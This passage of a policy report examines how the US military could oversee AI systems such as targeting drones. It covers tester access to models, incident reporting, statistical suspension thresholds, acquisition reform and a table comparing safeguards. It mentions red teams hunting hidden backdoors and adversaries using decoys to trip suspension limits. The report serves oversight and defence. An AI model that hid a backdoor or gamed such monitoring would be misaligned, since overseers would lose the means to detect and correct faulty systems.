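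Firms can fairly object to handing over a copy of a model, since it can be a company's most valuable secret and government networks leak. But testers don't always need a copy. They could run their own pictures through the model on a sealed computer at the vendor's office and leave with only the scores. That would be enough for most of the drone's testers, though not for a red team looking for hidden backdoors.

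### Monitoring that can suspend a system

The rules described so far apply mainly before or during a purchase. Monitoring, by contrast, grows with use, because each flight produces something to check. The June memorandum counts monitoring as part of controllability, which it defines as the ability to watch a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary.

The House's incident programme would be the first step towards monitoring across the whole department. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors would report AI incidents to a single official and be protected from retaliation. An incident would include any case in which AI did unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or performed much worse than it should. Near misses would count too. They are far more common than disasters, and testers can learn from them without anyone dying. The department would also need a way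 to obtain the logs and model information behind each report.

The official would classify each incident as needing a local, programme-level or department-wide response. Only for department-wide incidents would the Secretary have to require a written plan and proof that the fixes were in place "before continued operational use". So the official's choice of category decides whether use has to stop. If the official classed the drone's confusion over ambulances as a programme matter, the fleet could keep flying while engineers worked on the problem, although the official could still recommend restrictions. The text requires proof that a fix is in place, which is easier to provide than proof that it works.

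Suspension works best if the Army agrees on a limit before anyone is under pressure to keep flying. Suppose the recognition program normally marks the wrong vehicle once in 500 uses, and a monitoring team checks 1,000 uses a week. The team would normally find about two errors a week. If the Army suspends the program when the team finds eight or more in a week, chance alone would cause a needless suspension roughly once in 17 years. If snow raised the error rate to 1 in 50, the team would almost certainly find enough errors to trigger a suspension within a week.

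A smaller team that could check only 50 uses a week would do far worse. If the Army set the limit at two errors, the team would take nearly four weeks on average to notice the same problem, and needless suspensions would come about every four years. To check 1,000 uses a week per fleet, the larger team needs people to find out what each marked vehicle really was, and most programmes have not budgeted for them.

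An enemy who learned the limit might set out decoys until the Army grounded its own drones. Grounding a sound fleet during a battle could cause as many deaths as flying a faulty one. A partial suspension would reduce both risks. The drones could stop marking vehicles but keep sending pictures, so soldiers would still have a view of the ground.

Evidence that suspension works comes mostly from trials. Anduril's boats stopped themselves when they failed to follow instructions, and General Atomics' uncrewed jet stayed on the ground for six weeks until engineers fixed its autopilot. There is no public record of an armed force suspending an AI targeting program during a war.

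### The dispute over acquisition reform

Many of these rules would slow purchases at a time when Congress and the Pentagon are trying to speed them up. In October 2025, while Congress was still writing the FY2026 act, the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the bill would cut back requirements for contractor disclosures and product testing. The disclosures help the department understand what a product really costs, and the tests show whether it can do what its maker promises. With less of both, the department would have to rely more on contractors' own claims about cost and performance.

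Stimson's warning came before the final act, which included a protection Stimson would presumably welcome in its rule on DOT&E's funding. Lawmakers loosened some controls and tightened others. The Pentagon has made full use of the freedom to go faster, but the FY2027 request suggests it has ignored the duty to fund its testers.

Reformers still see a use for testing. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to drop, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. An Army programme takes a similar approach. Manning told the Senate that it puts speed ahead of perfection but also calls for soldiers to try equipment early and for proof of demand before any large purchase. GAO's auditors have also asked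 for early trials with users.

If the reformers keep to this, it is a serious condition on fielding, because a drone that fails in front of soldiers would lose its funding however good its paperwork. The Pentagon has begun to buy this way. In September the start-up Vector finished fourth in the long-range strike part of a Drone Dominance competition, which earned it an order for 5,000 drones.

However, the winner of a competition can score higher than its true performance through luck. Suppose 20 firms each fly 30 missions, and every drone has the same true success rate of 80%. There is about a 60% chance that at least one firm's drone succeeds on 28 or more missions (93%). The Pentagon would then order thousands of drones expecting far better results than it will get. Flying the winner through 30 fresh missions before placing the order would correct most of this overestimate at little cost.

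Competitions also measure only what the judges score. If judges count destroyed targets but not tractors misidentified as tanks, firms will build drones that identify tanks too readily. Combat performance has the same weakness as a measure, and a worse one is that the people who discover a fault are in danger when they do. West and Strasiser's letter doesn't specify when operational testing will start.

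The House's fast route for commercial models shows how one rule might cover both capability and safeguards. It aims to put new models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and it would include hostile testing, a register of each version's performance, and compliance with existing test rules. But the CDAO would have to measure and report only how long each step takes. A yearly count of the faults found before and after release would be a small addition, and would show whether the 30-day goal was causing more faults to be missed.

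Field reports that lawmakers also worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has. This weakens the argument that test laws cause most of the delay. If officials aren't using their existing powers, giving them more may save little time.

### The mechanisms compared

Some of these rules depend on others. If nobody has staffed the test office, holding back money until a test is done will only cause a queue. Monitoring needs logs, which a contract has to provide for. A published total would show whether a spending floor had paid for new tests or only for existing work under a new label.

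The rules also differ in how soon they could take effect. The Pentagon could write new contract terms or publish a total on its own authority within months. Floors, staffing ratios and withholding money all require Congress, which was still negotiating disputes left over from last year in the first week of December.

| Mechanism | Does it grow as armed forces field more AI? | Existing or proposed example | Likeliest way to fail |
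|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Yes, in proportion to the budget | Small-business share of research money | Relabelling, or a budget that never arrives |
| Protected budget line | Only if Congress raises it | DOT&E's account | The next request cuts it |
| Published total | No, but it shows whether safeguards keep up | None for military AI in the United States or Britain | Programmes count different things |
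| Condition on fielding | Yes, with each system it covers | Operational-test law, Directive 3000.09 | Waivers, cost thresholds and later updates |
| Money held back | Yes, if it is a share of the programme | Part of Hegseth's travel budget | A thin report releases the money |
| Minimum staffing | Only if the law sets a ratio | "Sufficient" staff for DOT&E | Vacant posts, or a shorter list of weapons |
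| Access through contracts | Yes, with each new contract | September rules on AI coding services | Old contracts and trade secrets |
| Monitoring that can suspend | Yes, with each use | House bill's incident programme | Too few people to check the outputs |
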